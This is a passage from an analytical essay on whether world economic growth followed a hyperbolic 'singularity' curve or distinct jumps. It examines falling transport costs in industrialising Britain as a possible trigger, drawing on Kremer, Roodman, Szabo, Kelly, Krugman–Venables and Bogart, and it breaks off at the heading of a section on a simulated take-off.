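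The exact day in von Foerster's forecast was a joke. It was his birthday, as the population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The paper allows an error of five and a half years either way, so the forecast technically has until 2032, but it is already clearly wrong, with about 8.3 billion people alive and population growth below 1 per cent a year. Von Foerster didn't expect an infinite population. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he thought that social, biological or ecological limits would act as a "people-stat", a thermostat for population.

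The serious part of the paper was its explanation of why a population's growth rate might depend on its size. If two populations with no contact each grow by 1 per cent a year, their total also grows by 1 per cent. For a larger population to grow faster, people have to help one another, for example by copying inventions.

The economist Michael Kremer turned this into a model of economic history in 1993. More people have more ideas. Everybody can use an idea without using it up, so better technology spreads and allows the land to feed more people, who have more ideas in turn. Kremer usually assumed that income per person stayed fixed near subsistence, so that gains in output became extra people. The resulting equation is

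growth rate = s × y^B

where y is population, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. In the notation of the feedback equation, B is r − 1, so with any B above zero the curve reaches infinity in finite time. Using population figures going back a million years, Kremer estimated B at slightly above 1, which means that a population twice as large grows about twice as fast. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar pattern in DeLong's output figures. But DeLong calculated those figures from population estimates, so the agreement adds little.

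Roodman added chance to the model. A plague or a war shrinks the economy, which slows its later growth, so one early shock can delay everything that follows by centuries. Fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, the model gives B = 0.55, which means each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by 46 per cent. Most of the historical figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. On a graph with suitable scales, the whole record is close to a straight line, and the agricultural and industrial revolutions are small deviations from it.

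In this model, output has an even chance of reaching infinity by 2047. Roodman doesn't believe it will, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it might shoot up or collapse. Altering the ancient figures within their error ranges barely moves the date. But when the data include the years before 10,000 BC and annual figures for recent decades, the model implies a 98 per cent chance that economic growth would never have taken off.

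Roodman tested each historical output figure against a model of smooth acceleration fitted only to earlier figures. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the model's simulated paths, and output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th. The figures since 1990 were all low relative to those paths. Growth was therefore faster in the nineteenth century than smooth acceleration predicts, and slower in recent decades, as one would expect from a jump followed by steady growth.

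### Why did population leave the curve?

Population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) shows that total population takes decades to reflect a change in the growth rate, and that von Foerster's curve stayed close to the real figures until the 1990s.

The limit that von Foerster expected did arrive, but overcrowding had little to do with it. Women had an average of about five children in the early 1950s and about two and a half by the late 2010s. The economist Oded Galor argues that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. This broke Kremer's loop, in which extra output led to a larger population, and extra output now mostly raises incomes instead.

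World output growth has held up better than population growth, and output doubled between 2000 and 2019. At B = 0.55, that doubling should have raised the growth rate by nearly half, but nothing like that happened.

In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Open Philanthropy, 2021), Tom Davidson tried to explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth that followed. If ideas get harder to find, steady growth requires ever more people looking for them. Growth could accelerate while extra output led to more people, but once that link ended, growth could at best stay steady. Sufficiently advanced AI might restart the acceleration, because extra output could then buy machines that do research.

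This is the neatest account of the whole record, but US history doesn't fit it easily. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7 per cent. A rising share of people doing research could have offset the slower population growth for a while, but not forever.

### Is there enough evidence for the curve?

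In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, finds almost nothing in the historical data to support a long hyperbolic trend. He accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that this continued an acceleration already under way. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in an older book.

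Whether growth appears to have sped up or slowed down after AD 1 depends on a guess about the population at that date. The usual estimates are 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. On these figures, the population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and about every 1,130 years after it, so growth sped up. If the population in AD 1 was actually 50 per cent higher, at 255 million, it doubled about every 1,670 years before that date and every 2,040 years after it, so growth slowed down. An error of that size is well within the 75 per cent range for AD 1.

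Garfinkel also fitted Kremer's equation to the population figures up to 1700 and found that B could lie anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which would mean plain exponential growth. He put little weight on this result because the data are so poor. He also examined archaeological records that use radiocarbon dates to track population. These often show regional bursts of growth, which the archaeologists tend to link to the start of intensive farming.

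In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He still thought a single noisy curve more plausible than three exponentials, because it needs fewer assumptions and fits the period after 1500, where the data are best and growth rose gradually. He argued that people consider three exponentials mainly because of the popular belief that the revolutions were sudden, and that this belief is no better founded than the numbers Garfinkel rejects. Garfinkel answered that a messy transition lasting several centuries needn't look like a sum of exponentials, and that even the data after 1500 are rough.

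Roodman, who also replied, thought Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above zero, since a curve with B = 0.5 also reaches infinity. This objection is fair, because Garfinkel's range counts against Kremer's estimate but can't distinguish steady exponential growth from something close to Roodman's own curve. Roodman also wanted critics to specify how far history can depart from a model by chance, because without that any curve can be said to fit. But he liked the radiocarbon evidence and was open to the idea that growth had accelerated in episodes, perhaps all of them in the past.

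The evidence favors a distinct industrial transition over a smooth curve, mainly because of the three high figures in Roodman's own test. The world totals can't settle whether farming also brought a break, but there is a good argument that it did, which even Christiano accepts in principle. Food that people grow can increase much faster than food they find, so growth should pick up once most food comes from farms.

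### Has the singularity already happened?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in 2010 that the singularity has already happened. In his view it was the Industrial Revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and it "was over by the close of 1918". DeLong (2013), in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"*, agrees and reprints Shalizi's checklist, which includes unpredictable exponential growth in technology, a disorienting change in how people live, and vast new inhuman systems for processing information, by which Shalizi means markets and bureaucracies.

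This claim covers two of Bostrom's three meanings of "singularity", very fast progress and unpredictability, and offers a substitute for the third, superintelligence. As a claim about growth, it is best read as describing the size of the industrial jump. With a doubling time of 900 years, output rises by about 8 per cent in a century, so DeLong can treat the economy before 1800 as a background that changed little over a century. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century by the figures Hanson used, which include a generous allowance for better and more varied goods.

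Shalizi's end date of 1918 has some support, since output ran furthest ahead of Roodman's curve in 1820, 1870 and 1913. But world output grew faster after 1950 than it had before the First World War, as industry spread to poorer countries. DeLong describes the transformation as only half complete, with most of the world's people still partway through it.

Farming was the bigger jump in growth rate, multiplying it by 250, while industry multiplied it by 60. But people saw more change in a lifetime under industry, because growth was already faster when it began. Over a 70-year life, a farmer would have seen world output rise by about 5 per cent. In the industrial era, with output doubling every 15 years, it rises 25-fold over the same period.

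DeLong adds that people may never again see such a profound change happen so quickly, but that doesn't follow from the size of the last one. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson draws the opposite conclusion from the Industrial Revolution. He argues that it deserves to be called a singularity, so another could follow.

### What would this mean for a threshold?

If growth jumped, there should be a reason why the new mode was impossible or tiny before. Hanson suggests two. A mode might need an economy of a certain size or density, or a certain level of technology, before it can work at all. Or people might discover new modes by chance, with the number of chances growing in line with the economy. In both cases the jump could depend on the scale of the economy, but only a minimum scale gives a definite critical value, because chance discovery just makes a transition more likely as the economy grows.

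In Hanson's model, whatever triggered industrial growth should already have been growing at the industrial rate while it was too small to affect total output. He suggested science as one candidate. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He called this only weak evidence, since many things grow quickly while they are small.

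If growth followed a single hyperbolic curve, farming and industry need no separate triggers. Throughout history, more people produced more ideas, which in turn supported more people, and growth was faster in 1800 than in 800 because the world had more people. Cheap transport or coal might explain why industry began in Britain, or why it came a century early or late, but the acceleration would have come anyway. On this reading, the change around 1970 most needs explaining, because higher output stopped leading to more children and growth fell below the curve.

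Whether history consists of separate jumps or one acceleration makes less difference to forecasts than one might expect. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that explosive growth this century is plausible on either reading, though he thinks his case would be somewhat weaker if the jumps were separate. Roodman notes that a long enough series of Hanson's jumps would also lead to a singularity. If each mode lasts about ten doublings and has a doubling time one hundredth of the previous mode's, the lengths of the modes add up to a finite time, as Ord's Zeno condition requires. Hanson, however, expected physical limits to end the series within a few decades of the next transition.

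Whether growth jumped or accelerated smoothly matters a great deal for explaining the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel lists seven ways farming economies differed from modern ones. For example, they got most of their energy from plants, nearly everyone was poor and uneducated, there was hardly any organised research, and goods and messages travelled no faster than the wind or an animal could carry them. Christiano objected that a long list makes a jump less likely, because seven causes changing independently would produce smooth growth. Garfinkel replied that the seven did change within the same few centuries, and that historians describe some as triggering others. He admitted that these historical accounts are never very satisfying and that the timing remains somewhat mysterious.

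## How could falling transport costs start a growth transition?

Slow and costly transport has perhaps the oldest theory behind it of all the differences Garfinkel lists between farming economies and modern ones. Adam Smith (1776) argued in *The Wealth of Nations* (chapter "That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market") that people can specialise only as far as they can sell what they make. A full-time nailer could make a thousand nails a day, or 300,000 in a working year. But in the remote Highlands of Scotland he could not have sold one day's output in a year, so nobody there made nails for a living. Highland farmers did their own butchering, baking and brewing, and a country carpenter also made wheels, ploughs and carts.

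**Smithian growth** is growth from wider markets and finer division of labour. It doesn't require new machines. If a better road lets a nailer sell in fifty villages instead of one, he can give up farming and make nails all year, and the farmers who buy from him can spend more time farming.

### Why was land transport so expensive?

Smith compared two ways of moving goods between London and Edinburgh. A waggon with two men and eight horses carried nearly four tons there and back in about six weeks. A ship with a crew of six or eight carried 200 tons in about the same time. To move the ship's cargo by road, a merchant would have had to pay for 50 waggons, 100 men and 400 horses.

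A note in Econlib's edition suggests that Smith exaggerated the ship's advantage. William Playfair, who edited the book in 1805, thought such a waggon could carry eight tons, although roads had been improving for thirty years by then. But Playfair also reported that sending goods from London to Calcutta by sea cost the same as sending them from London to Leeds by land, even though the voyage was more than fifty times as long.

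Before the railways, animals and porters supplied nearly all the power for land transport, and they had to be fed. A horse that pulled half a ton in one of Smith's waggons could tow a barge of thirty tons or more along a canal. But England had hardly any canals before 1700, and many of its roads turned to mud in winter. Where waggons couldn't pass, carriers used packhorses, which took about an eighth of a ton each.

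Water transport mostly helped people who lived near water. Smith observed that industry developed first along coasts and navigable rivers and often reached the inland parts of a country much later. He thought rivers and canals had helped make Egypt, Bengal and eastern China rich so early.

### Szabo's fourth-power rule

The computer scientist Nick Szabo turned Smith's principle into a formula. In *Transportation, divergence, and the industrial revolution* (2014), he argued that the value of a land transport network rises with the inverse fourth power of the cost of transport.

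A port that can afford to bring in goods from ten miles away might have 100 useful sites (mines, farms and forests) within that distance. If the cost per mile halves, the same money pays for twenty miles. A circle with twice the radius has four times the area, so it contains about 400 sites if they are evenly spread. Szabo then applied Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb from computer networking that a network's value grows with the square of the number of members, because any two of them can connect. A hundred sites form 4,950 pairs and 400 sites form 79,800, about sixteen times as many.

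Szabo admitted that an exponent of 4 will usually be too high, because some connections are redundant. For example, an ironworks with one good coal mine nearby gains little from a second.

Odlyzko and Tilly (2005), in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law*, proposed that a network's value grows as n log n instead of n². This happens, for example, if each member's second most valuable contact is worth half as much as the best one, the third is worth a third as much, and so on. Each member's contacts are then worth about log n in total. Going from 100 to 400 sites multiplies the network's value by about 5, compared with 16 under n² and 4 if each site adds a fixed amount.

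| If value grows as | Transport 10% cheaper | Half the cost | A quarter of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 1.2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| n log n, starting from 100 sites | 1.3 times | 5 times | 26 times |
| n² | 1.5 times | 16 times | 256 times |

The online essay *Metcalfe's Law* defends the square law on the grounds that it fits data from Facebook and the Chinese internet company Tencent. Those data are a poor guide to transport by cart, because messaging a distant friend costs no more than messaging a neighbour, whereas a distant mine is expensive to use even if carts can reach it.

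The gain is likely to be less than sixteenfold for two other reasons. First, when the number of sites quadruples, total output rises sixteenfold only if each site becomes four times as productive, which is a lot to expect from specialisation alone. Second, the rule describes the area around a single port or town. Across a whole country the number of sites is fixed, so halving the cost of transport gives each site four times as many partners, which only quadruples the number of pairs within reach of each other.

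The rule has no critical level of transport cost, whatever the right exponent is. If transport costs fall by 1 per cent a year, the fourth-power rule makes the network's value grow by about 4 per cent a year, whether carrying a ton for a mile costs a shilling or a penny. Growth speeds up only if costs start to fall faster, and it ends when they stop falling. The rule could therefore explain why a modest improvement in transport had a large effect, but not why growth changed at a particular level of cost.

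### The draft-horse story

Szabo used the rule to explain why industry began in north-western Europe. From about AD 1000, farmers there gradually replaced oxen with horses, which they fed on hay, oats and other fodder crops. Szabo estimated that by the eve of the Industrial Revolution, horses had halved the cost of moving goods by land and roughly doubled the speed. Better wheels and roads lowered the cost further, and horses also towed barges on the growing network of canals. In China, by contrast, population pressure shifted transport from oxen towards human porters, who were much more expensive.

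Early industry depended on heavy, cheap materials such as coal and iron ore. In most of the world, Szabo wrote, carrying them more than a dozen miles by land cost too much, and even a horse on a rural road could typically haul coal or wood less than twenty miles. Water transport was far cheaper, but few mines lay next to a navigable river, so whether a mine could be used often depended on the few miles of land between it and the water. Cheaper carts and cheaper ships made each other more valuable, because ships were useless to a mine that could not get its output to a port.

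Horses also made their own feed cheaper by pulling the machines that cut the hay and the carts that took it to the mines. They drove pumps and early textile machines too. Szabo thought that this system made north-western Europe's lead almost inevitable. After about 1830, steam engines and railways took over much of the work. Other countries could copy them without first breeding better horses, and Japan did so.

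This story comes closer to a threshold than the formula does. A mine fifteen miles from the nearest canal is worthless if coal can profitably travel only twelve miles by road, and becomes usable once it can travel fifteen. But mines lie at different distances from canals, so a gradual fall in costs brings them into use one after another. The economy as a whole would change suddenly only if many mines lay at about the same distance, or if connecting some of them changed the prospects of the rest.

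### Kelly's critical density

Kelly (1997), in *The dynamics of Smithian growth*, modelled an economy in which connections do change each other's value. Below a critical density of transport links, the economy consists of isolated local markets where people can specialise only a little. Above that density, the local markets begin to merge into one that covers the whole economy, and growth accelerates. Kelly applied the model to China under the Sung dynasty, where historians attribute a commercial revolution to a new national network of waterways.

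The village roads described earlier show why such a threshold exists, and a short equation gives its size. Let c be the average number of links per place and S the share of all places that belong to the largest connected cluster. If links join places at random, a place is outside that cluster only when none of its links leads into it, and in a large network the probability of this is e^(−cS). Therefore

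S = 1 − e^(−cS)

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is S = 0. Above 1, there is also a positive solution, which gives the size of the cluster. Two places can trade if both are in the cluster, so the share of pairs that can trade is S².

| Average links per place | Places in the largest cluster | Pairs of places that can trade |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| 1.1 | 18% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 34% |
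| 2 | 80% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 88% |

Raising the number of links per place from 1.1 to 1.5, an increase of 36 per cent, multiplies the number of pairs that can trade by eleven. Under Szabo's rule, 36 per cent more sites would give only 1.9 times as many pairs. Far above the critical value, Szabo's rule gives the larger increase. Going from 2 links per place to 3 raises the number of pairs that can trade by 39 per cent, while Szabo's rule would more than double it.

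In this simple network, a road is as likely to join two distant places as two neighbours. Kelly's later paper, *Technological Progress under Learning by Imitation*, uses a more realistic network, in which places are scattered across a plain and nearby places are more likely to be linked. As links multiply, small clusters of connected places grow until they merge into one large cluster. The critical average number of links per place is also higher than one, because many links join places that already have neighbours in common. It is about 4.5 if every place is linked to all others within a fixed distance.

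The later paper also casts doubt on Szabo's assumption that halving the cost of transport doubles a trader's reach. In Kelly's model, two places have a link if enough trade passes between them. Cheaper transport helps a town's nearby suppliers as well as its distant ones, so the distant ones remain at a disadvantage. How much farther the links extend depends on how easily buyers switch between the goods of different towns. If the elasticity of substitution (the standard measure of this) is 5, halving the cost extends the links by only 15 per cent and gives each place about 32 per cent more of them, which is still enough to matter for an economy just below the critical value.

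In the same model, doubling the population of every town has the same effect on the links as halving the cost of transport. Population growth alone could therefore take an economy across Kelly's threshold, and a historian who found that markets had fused would still have to work out whether population growth or cheaper transport was responsible.

Joining markets raises output once, as the road network showed, so it isn't enough to start a growth transition. In Kelly's later paper, practical skills also spread through the links, and a larger connected population speeds up technical progress because it is more likely to include exceptionally able people for others to imitate. This effect is weak, since the best of 100 craftsmen is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million is only about 4.9 above it. Faster progress may also fade as techniques become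 harder to copy. In *Linkages, Thresholds, and Development*, Kelly (2001) found a similar threshold in chains of inventions, which gradually die out if each invention is too unlikely to lead to another.

### Two regions and one industrial core

Cheaper trade can also change where industry is located. Krugman and Venables (1995), in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, imagined two regions, North and South, with the same technology and the same number of workers. Workers cannot move between the regions. Both regions produce food and manufactured goods. Factories use one another's products as parts, and a larger factory produces more cheaply. The cost of trade is the number of units a factory must ship for one to arrive, so a cost of 2 means half of each shipment is lost on the way.

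Suppose North gains one extra factory. The new factory buys parts from its neighbours and sells them parts that they no longer have to import. Both effects make North a better place for the next factory. But the new factory also competes with its neighbours for local buyers, while the cost of trade protects factories in South from northern competition. When trade costs are high, the effect of competition outweighs the advantage of nearby customers and suppliers, and industry stays evenly divided. Below a critical cost, that advantage outweighs the competition, and industry gathers in North.

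Krugman and Venables derived the critical transport cost (t) from the share of parts in a factory's costs (μ) and a measure of how readily buyers switch between competing products (σ).

t^(σ−1) = (1 + μ)(σ(1 + μ) − 1) / [(1 − μ)(σ(1 − μ) − 1)]

The table converts the critical cost into the share of each shipment that is lost on the way.

| Share of parts in costs (μ) | Critical loss if σ = 3 | Critical loss if σ = 5 | Critical loss if σ = 7 |
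|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 55% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 47% | 33% |
| 0.7 | None | 67% | 49% |

In the main example, μ is 0.5 and σ is 5, so the even division breaks down when trade costs fall below 1.90, which is a loss of 47 per cent in transit. Elsewhere in the table, the critical loss ranges from 20 to 78 per cent. In the case marked "None", industry concentrates however high trade costs are. If factories used no parts, it would never concentrate. The model gives a clear mechanism, but predicting the critical cost would require good estimates of μ and σ.

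At a trade cost of 2, slightly above the critical value, industry stays evenly divided if it starts that way, but stays in one region if it has already gathered there. A small rise in trade costs after industry has gathered would therefore not disperse it. If costs continue to fall, distance eventually matters so little that South's lower wages attract factories back, and the income gap that the earlier fall in costs created closes.

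Krugman and Venables were writing about fears of globalisation in the 1990s, not about the origins of industry. They warned that anyone offering a single cause for such large trends must do so "with tongue firmly in cheek". They thought other factors, such as changes in production technology, had very likely mattered more than transport costs.

Their threshold also changes where goods are made but not the long-run growth rate, as Baldwin, Martin and Ottaviano point out in *Global Income Divergence, Trade and Industrialisation* (1998; journal version 2001). The paper makes a similar criticism of Kelly's 1997 model, in which the take-off is only temporary, and adds that the model does not explain why only some economies took off.

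In Baldwin and colleagues' model, growth comes from inventing new products, and invention gets cheaper with experience. Inventors can use everything learned in their own region but only a fraction, λ, of what people learn in the other. When industry is evenly divided between the regions, each inventor therefore lacks access to much of the world's experience. When trade costs fall below a critical value, industry gathers in one region, North, and so does the experience. Invention becomes permanently cheaper, and growth in both regions settles at a higher rate.

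The values Baldwin and colleagues use to illustrate their model include λ = 0.7 and a 30 per cent share of consumer spending on manufactured goods. With these two values, the critical trade cost is about 1.6, and real incomes grow by 1.2 per cent a year before the transition and 1.65 per cent after it, so the doubling time falls from 58 years to 42. Growth speeds up by a factor of less than 1.5, far below the factor of about 60 implied by Hanson's figures for the arrival of industry.

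A larger take-off requires knowledge to travel less well. The next table changes λ and keeps the other values the same.

| Share of the other region's experience that inventors can use (λ) | Critical trade cost | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2% a year | 1.65% a year |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 0.6% a year | 1.65% a year |
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 0.3% a year | 1.65% a year |

Even at λ = 0.1, growth speeds up only five- or sixfold. Baldwin and colleagues did not choose their values to match history, and they call the model far too simple to track two centuries of growth. Still, the table shows that λ determines both how large the take-off is and how early it comes. If hardly any knowledge crosses between regions, industry concentrates while trade is still very expensive.

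North and South diverge in their level of income while industry is moving. Once the move is complete, South grows as fast as North, although it invents nothing, because it can trade its food for a growing variety of northern goods. Whether South ends up better off than before depends on how much people spend on manufactures. If they spend 17 per cent of their budget, South never recovers its earlier welfare. At 30 per cent, it loses at first and gains later, and at 90 per cent it gains from the start.

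The model does not give a date or a duration for the take-off. Industry takes time to move because each region has to build up or run down its capital, and Baldwin and colleagues could not solve the equations for this transition period. They also describe an extended version in which inventors buy traded goods for their research. In that version, growth speeds up as trade gets cheaper, even before trade costs reach the critical value, and rises further once they pass it, so the threshold would be harder to see in the historical record.

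The two trade models also don't explain why Britain industrialised before India. In both, the regions start out identical, and an accident decides which one becomes the core. Szabo's horses could be that accident, or at least a reason for it, but Szabo was concerned with the cost of transport over the few miles between a mine and a canal. The trade models deal with the cost of doing business between regions, which in Baldwin and colleagues' version includes tariffs and language barriers as well as freight.

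### Did the singularity begin with cheaper transport?

The essayist David Perell has applied Szabo's argument to the singularity. His essay *The Singularity is Here* takes the phrase "dramatic and irreversible change" from a dictionary definition of the singularity and leaves out artificial intelligence. By that definition, Perell argues, the singularity began in western Europe at the end of the sixteenth century. Literacy and commercial law prepared the way, and a tenfold fall in the cost of land transport started industrialisation.

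Shalizi and DeLong had also placed the singularity in the past, but Perell adds a limiting variable, the cost of transport, and a mechanism. In this account, expensive transport kept markets small. As transport became cheaper, markets widened and encouraged innovation, which made transport cheaper still. McLaughlin, Coffey and Peretto build a similar loop into a formal growth model, in which transport is an input to all production.

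Perell writes that singularities "begin at the flip of a switch", but he doesn't give the critical transport cost at which the switch flipped. He dates the beginning both to the end of the sixteenth century and to the start of the Industrial Revolution, more than 150 years later. He also quotes the fourth-power rule without checking it against his own figure of a tenfold fall in costs. By that rule, the fall would multiply the value of the network by 10,000, but world output has grown only a few hundredfold since 1600, and much besides transport contributed to that growth.

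Measuring the loop's strength could supply a critical value. Suppose that a 1 per cent fall in transport costs raises output by 4 per cent, as Szabo's rule implies, and that each extra 1 per cent of output leads to inventions that lower transport costs by 0.1 per cent. The first fall then causes a second of 0.4 per cent, a third of 0.16 per cent, and so on. The falls keep shrinking and total about 1.7 per cent. To sustain the process, each extra 1 per cent of output would have to lower transport costs by at least 0.25 per cent. With the n log n rule and 100 to 400 sites, this minimum is about 0.42 per cent.

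Perell offers no estimate of this kind. The closest evidence in his essay is a study of American highways, in which a 1 per cent shorter journey between two places raised trade between them by 1.4 per cent. That supports the loop's first link, from transport to trade, but not its second, from trade to cheaper transport. Perell also concedes in a footnote that the industrial singularity followed an S-curve, with growth slowing from the 1970s. A self-sustaining loop would have slowed only if one of its two links had weakened.

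## Does the historical evidence support transport costs as the trigger?

*The Transport Revolution in Industrializing Britain*, a survey by the economist Dan Bogart, reports that the cost of moving a ton of goods one mile overland in Britain fell by 95 per cent between 1700 and 1870, after allowing for inflation. But that figure compares horse-drawn waggons with steam railways, which arrived after cotton mills had changed British industry and so came too late to be the trigger. The table gives Bogart's freight rates in shillings per ton-mile, at 1700 prices.

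| | 1700 | 1730–50 | 1790–1800 | 1840–50 | 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 1.20 | 1.17 | 0.70 | | |
| River or canal | 0.12 (old rivers) | 0.43 (improved rivers) | 0.25 (canals) | 0.12 (canals) | |
| Rail | | | | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Coal ship, Tyne to London | | 0.017 | 0.024 | 0.014 | |

Adjusted for inflation, road rates hardly moved before 1750 and then fell by about 40 per cent in fifty years. Carriers' actual charges rose in that period, but other prices nearly doubled. Rates for coal ships did not fall much before 1850, and war pushed them up around 1800.

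Moving goods by canal in 1840 cost a tenth as much as moving them by road in 1700, so Perell's tenfold fall in the cost of land transport did happen, but only in places that gained a canal. It was complete more than two centuries after he says the singularity began. By the 1790s, the switch from road to canal had cut costs a little under fivefold.

The figures start too late to test Szabo's claim that horses had halved the cost of haulage by the eve of the Industrial Revolution. Horses probably did not cause the fall that the figures show after 1750, since carriers had already used them for centuries. Bigger waggons and better organised carriers helped to lower costs, as did turnpike trusts, local bodies that Parliament allowed to charge tolls and repair roads. Bogart (2005) estimated that the trusts cut freight charges by 20 per cent on average, about half of the total decline.

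The timing fits a transport trigger reasonably well. Road transport rates began to fall after 1750 and the Duke of Bridgewater's canal reached Manchester in 1762, before the growth of British output picked up around 1780. But the timing alone doesn't show how much of that growth cheaper transport caused.

### What cheaper freight did for English towns

*Transport and urban growth in the First Industrial Revolution* (Alvarez-Palau, Bogart and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed answer. It maps the roads, rivers, canals and coastal routes of England and Wales as they were in 1680 and 1830, and computes the cheapest way to send freight between each pair of 590 towns. The model includes hills, canal locks, port fees and the cost of shifting a load from cart to boat. For the 461 towns with population figures at both ends of the period, the average cost of sending a ton to another town fell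 from 762 pence to 413.

New routes accounted for most of this saving. If carriers had charged 1830 rates on the network of 1680, the average would have been 692 pence, so cheaper rates account for only 70 of the 349 pence saved. Carriage by inland boat cost twice as much per mile in 1830 as in 1680, mainly because canals levied tolls, but boats now reached towns that no river had served. This looks more like Kelly's model, where the number of links matters, than like Szabo's rule, where each mile gets cheaper.

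To connect freight costs with town growth, the study uses market access, a measure of how many customers a place can reach, weighted by the cost of reaching them. In its simple form, the market access of town i is

MA_i = Σ pop_j / τ_ij²

Here pop_j is the population of another town j, and τ_ij is the trade cost, equal to 1 plus the freight cost divided by the price of the goods. A town of 10,000 people adds 2,500 to its neighbour's market access if the trade cost is 2, but 400 if it is 5. The main version of the measure also lowers a town's market access when its customers have good access to other suppliers.

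The researchers assumed that the goods were 92 per cent coal and 8 per cent grain. In 1680, sending a ton of these goods to another town cost on average 6.6 times what the producer received for them. By 1830 the ratio had fallen to 1.8. Roughly half of the fall came from higher coal and grain prices, and the rest from cheaper freight.

Alvarez-Palau and colleagues then compared each town's population growth between 1680 and 1841 with the growth of its market access, controlling for factors such as coal, climate, county and what its people did for a living in 1673. A town with 10 per cent more market access had about 2 per cent more people. They used this estimate to calculate how large the towns would have been in 1841 if trade costs had stayed at their 1680 level.

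| Town | Population in 1841 | With 1680 trade costs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 1,948,417 | 1,896,503 | −3% |
| Manchester | 311,269 | 248,800 | −20% |
| Liverpool | 286,487 | 259,886 | −9% |
| Birmingham | 182,922 | 138,388 | −24% |
| Sheffield | 111,091 | 83,582 | −25% |

The towns' combined population would have been 11.6 per cent lower. Inland towns would have lost the most people, because ports already had cheap transport in 1680.

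These effects are substantial but small next to the growth they are meant to explain. Manchester had about 2,500 people in 1680 and grew about 125-fold by 1841. On these estimates, it would still have grown a hundredfold if trade costs had stayed at their 1680 level.

However, the estimate has a serious limitation, because the calculation keeps everything else about each town, including its productivity, as it was in 1841. If wider markets encouraged people to invent and install better machines, as Smith and Szabo would expect, the calculation counts the resulting gain as productivity and not as an effect of transport. The estimate therefore includes the movement of people towards well-connected towns but omits any effect of transport on invention, on which a growth transition depends. The researchers also assume that most of the missing townspeople would have stayed in the countryside, so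 the 11.6 per cent is not a loss of national population or output.

The estimates for inland towns changed more between drafts than the total did. *Transport improvements, market access, and urban growth in the early industrial revolution* (Alvarez-Palau, Bogart and colleagues, 2022) put the total loss of urban population at 12.3 per cent, close to the later figure, and the loss in inland towns such as Manchester and Leeds at 40 per cent. The version in The Economic Journal (Alvarez-Palau, Bogart and colleagues, 2025) put the loss in inland towns at 20 to 25 per cent.

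None of these versions tests for a threshold, since each assumes that an extra 10 per cent of market access has the same effect at any level. The trade costs suggest why a threshold would be hard to spot. In 1680 the coal and grain mixture would have sold in a typical distant town for 7.6 times its original price, which would have ruled out most trade. Grain alone would have sold for about twice its price, and fine cloth, worth far more per ton, for only a little more. If Kelly is right about critical densities, the national market for cloth could have formed generations before the one for coal. If goods crossed their thresholds at different dates, the economy would speed up gradually.

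Transport also seems to have worked jointly with coal. The 2022 draft reports that better market access raised the population of towns on coalfields much more than that of other towns, which makes the growth harder to explain with a single limiting variable.

*Transport development and urban population change in the age of steam*, a follow-up by You, Bogart and colleagues, covers 415 towns between 1830 and 1911. In its main model, better market access reduced a town's growth on average, a result they call unexpected. One possible reason is that cheap transport helps big centres take business from small ones, as in the model by Krugman and Venables. The relation between transport and town growth before steam therefore does not hold in general.

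### Did growth build the canals?

Canals may have followed growth instead of causing it. Coal output in Lancashire more than tripled between 1773 and 1790, after work began on the Leeds and Liverpool canal, but the county was also booming because of new textile machinery. Bogart notes that local merchants and industrialists put up most of the money for canals, so a growing town could pay for its own canal.

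Alvarez-Palau and colleagues tried to get around this problem in several ways. Two neighbouring towns might get a canal because both are growing, so one test counted only access to towns more than 50 kilometres away. The estimated effect was slightly larger. Another test used the Grand Cross, a plan from the 1760s to join the Thames, Mersey, Severn and Trent. Seventeen small towns ended up beside its waterways although the planners had apparently not aimed to serve them, often because they lay on the flattest or shortest route. For any other town, getting cheaper transport to distant towns of this kind was close to accidental. An estimate based on these links was almost the same as the original. Finally, for 155 towns with older records, the researchers checked whether places that later gained market access had already been growing faster between 1560 and 1680, and found no clear sign that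 they had.

The evidence on roads is consistent with this. Bogart found that freight charges were stable just before turnpike trusts took over, so the trusts were not simply set up where charges were already falling.

These checks are convincing about which towns gained from better transport, but they cannot explain why Britain as a whole built so many roads and canals. Richer people send and buy more goods, and Bogart cites an estimate that each 1 per cent rise in income increased the use of transport by 2.5 per cent. On that estimate, rising incomes account for much of the growth in coastal trade in the eighteenth century and part of the growth in road transport.

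Trade also made transport cheaper, as when merchants paid for canals, though no one has measured how strong this effect was. Such reverse causation weakens the case for transport costs as the trigger, but Perell's loop requires it, because cheaper transport has to increase trade and trade has to make transport cheaper.

### A simulated take-off

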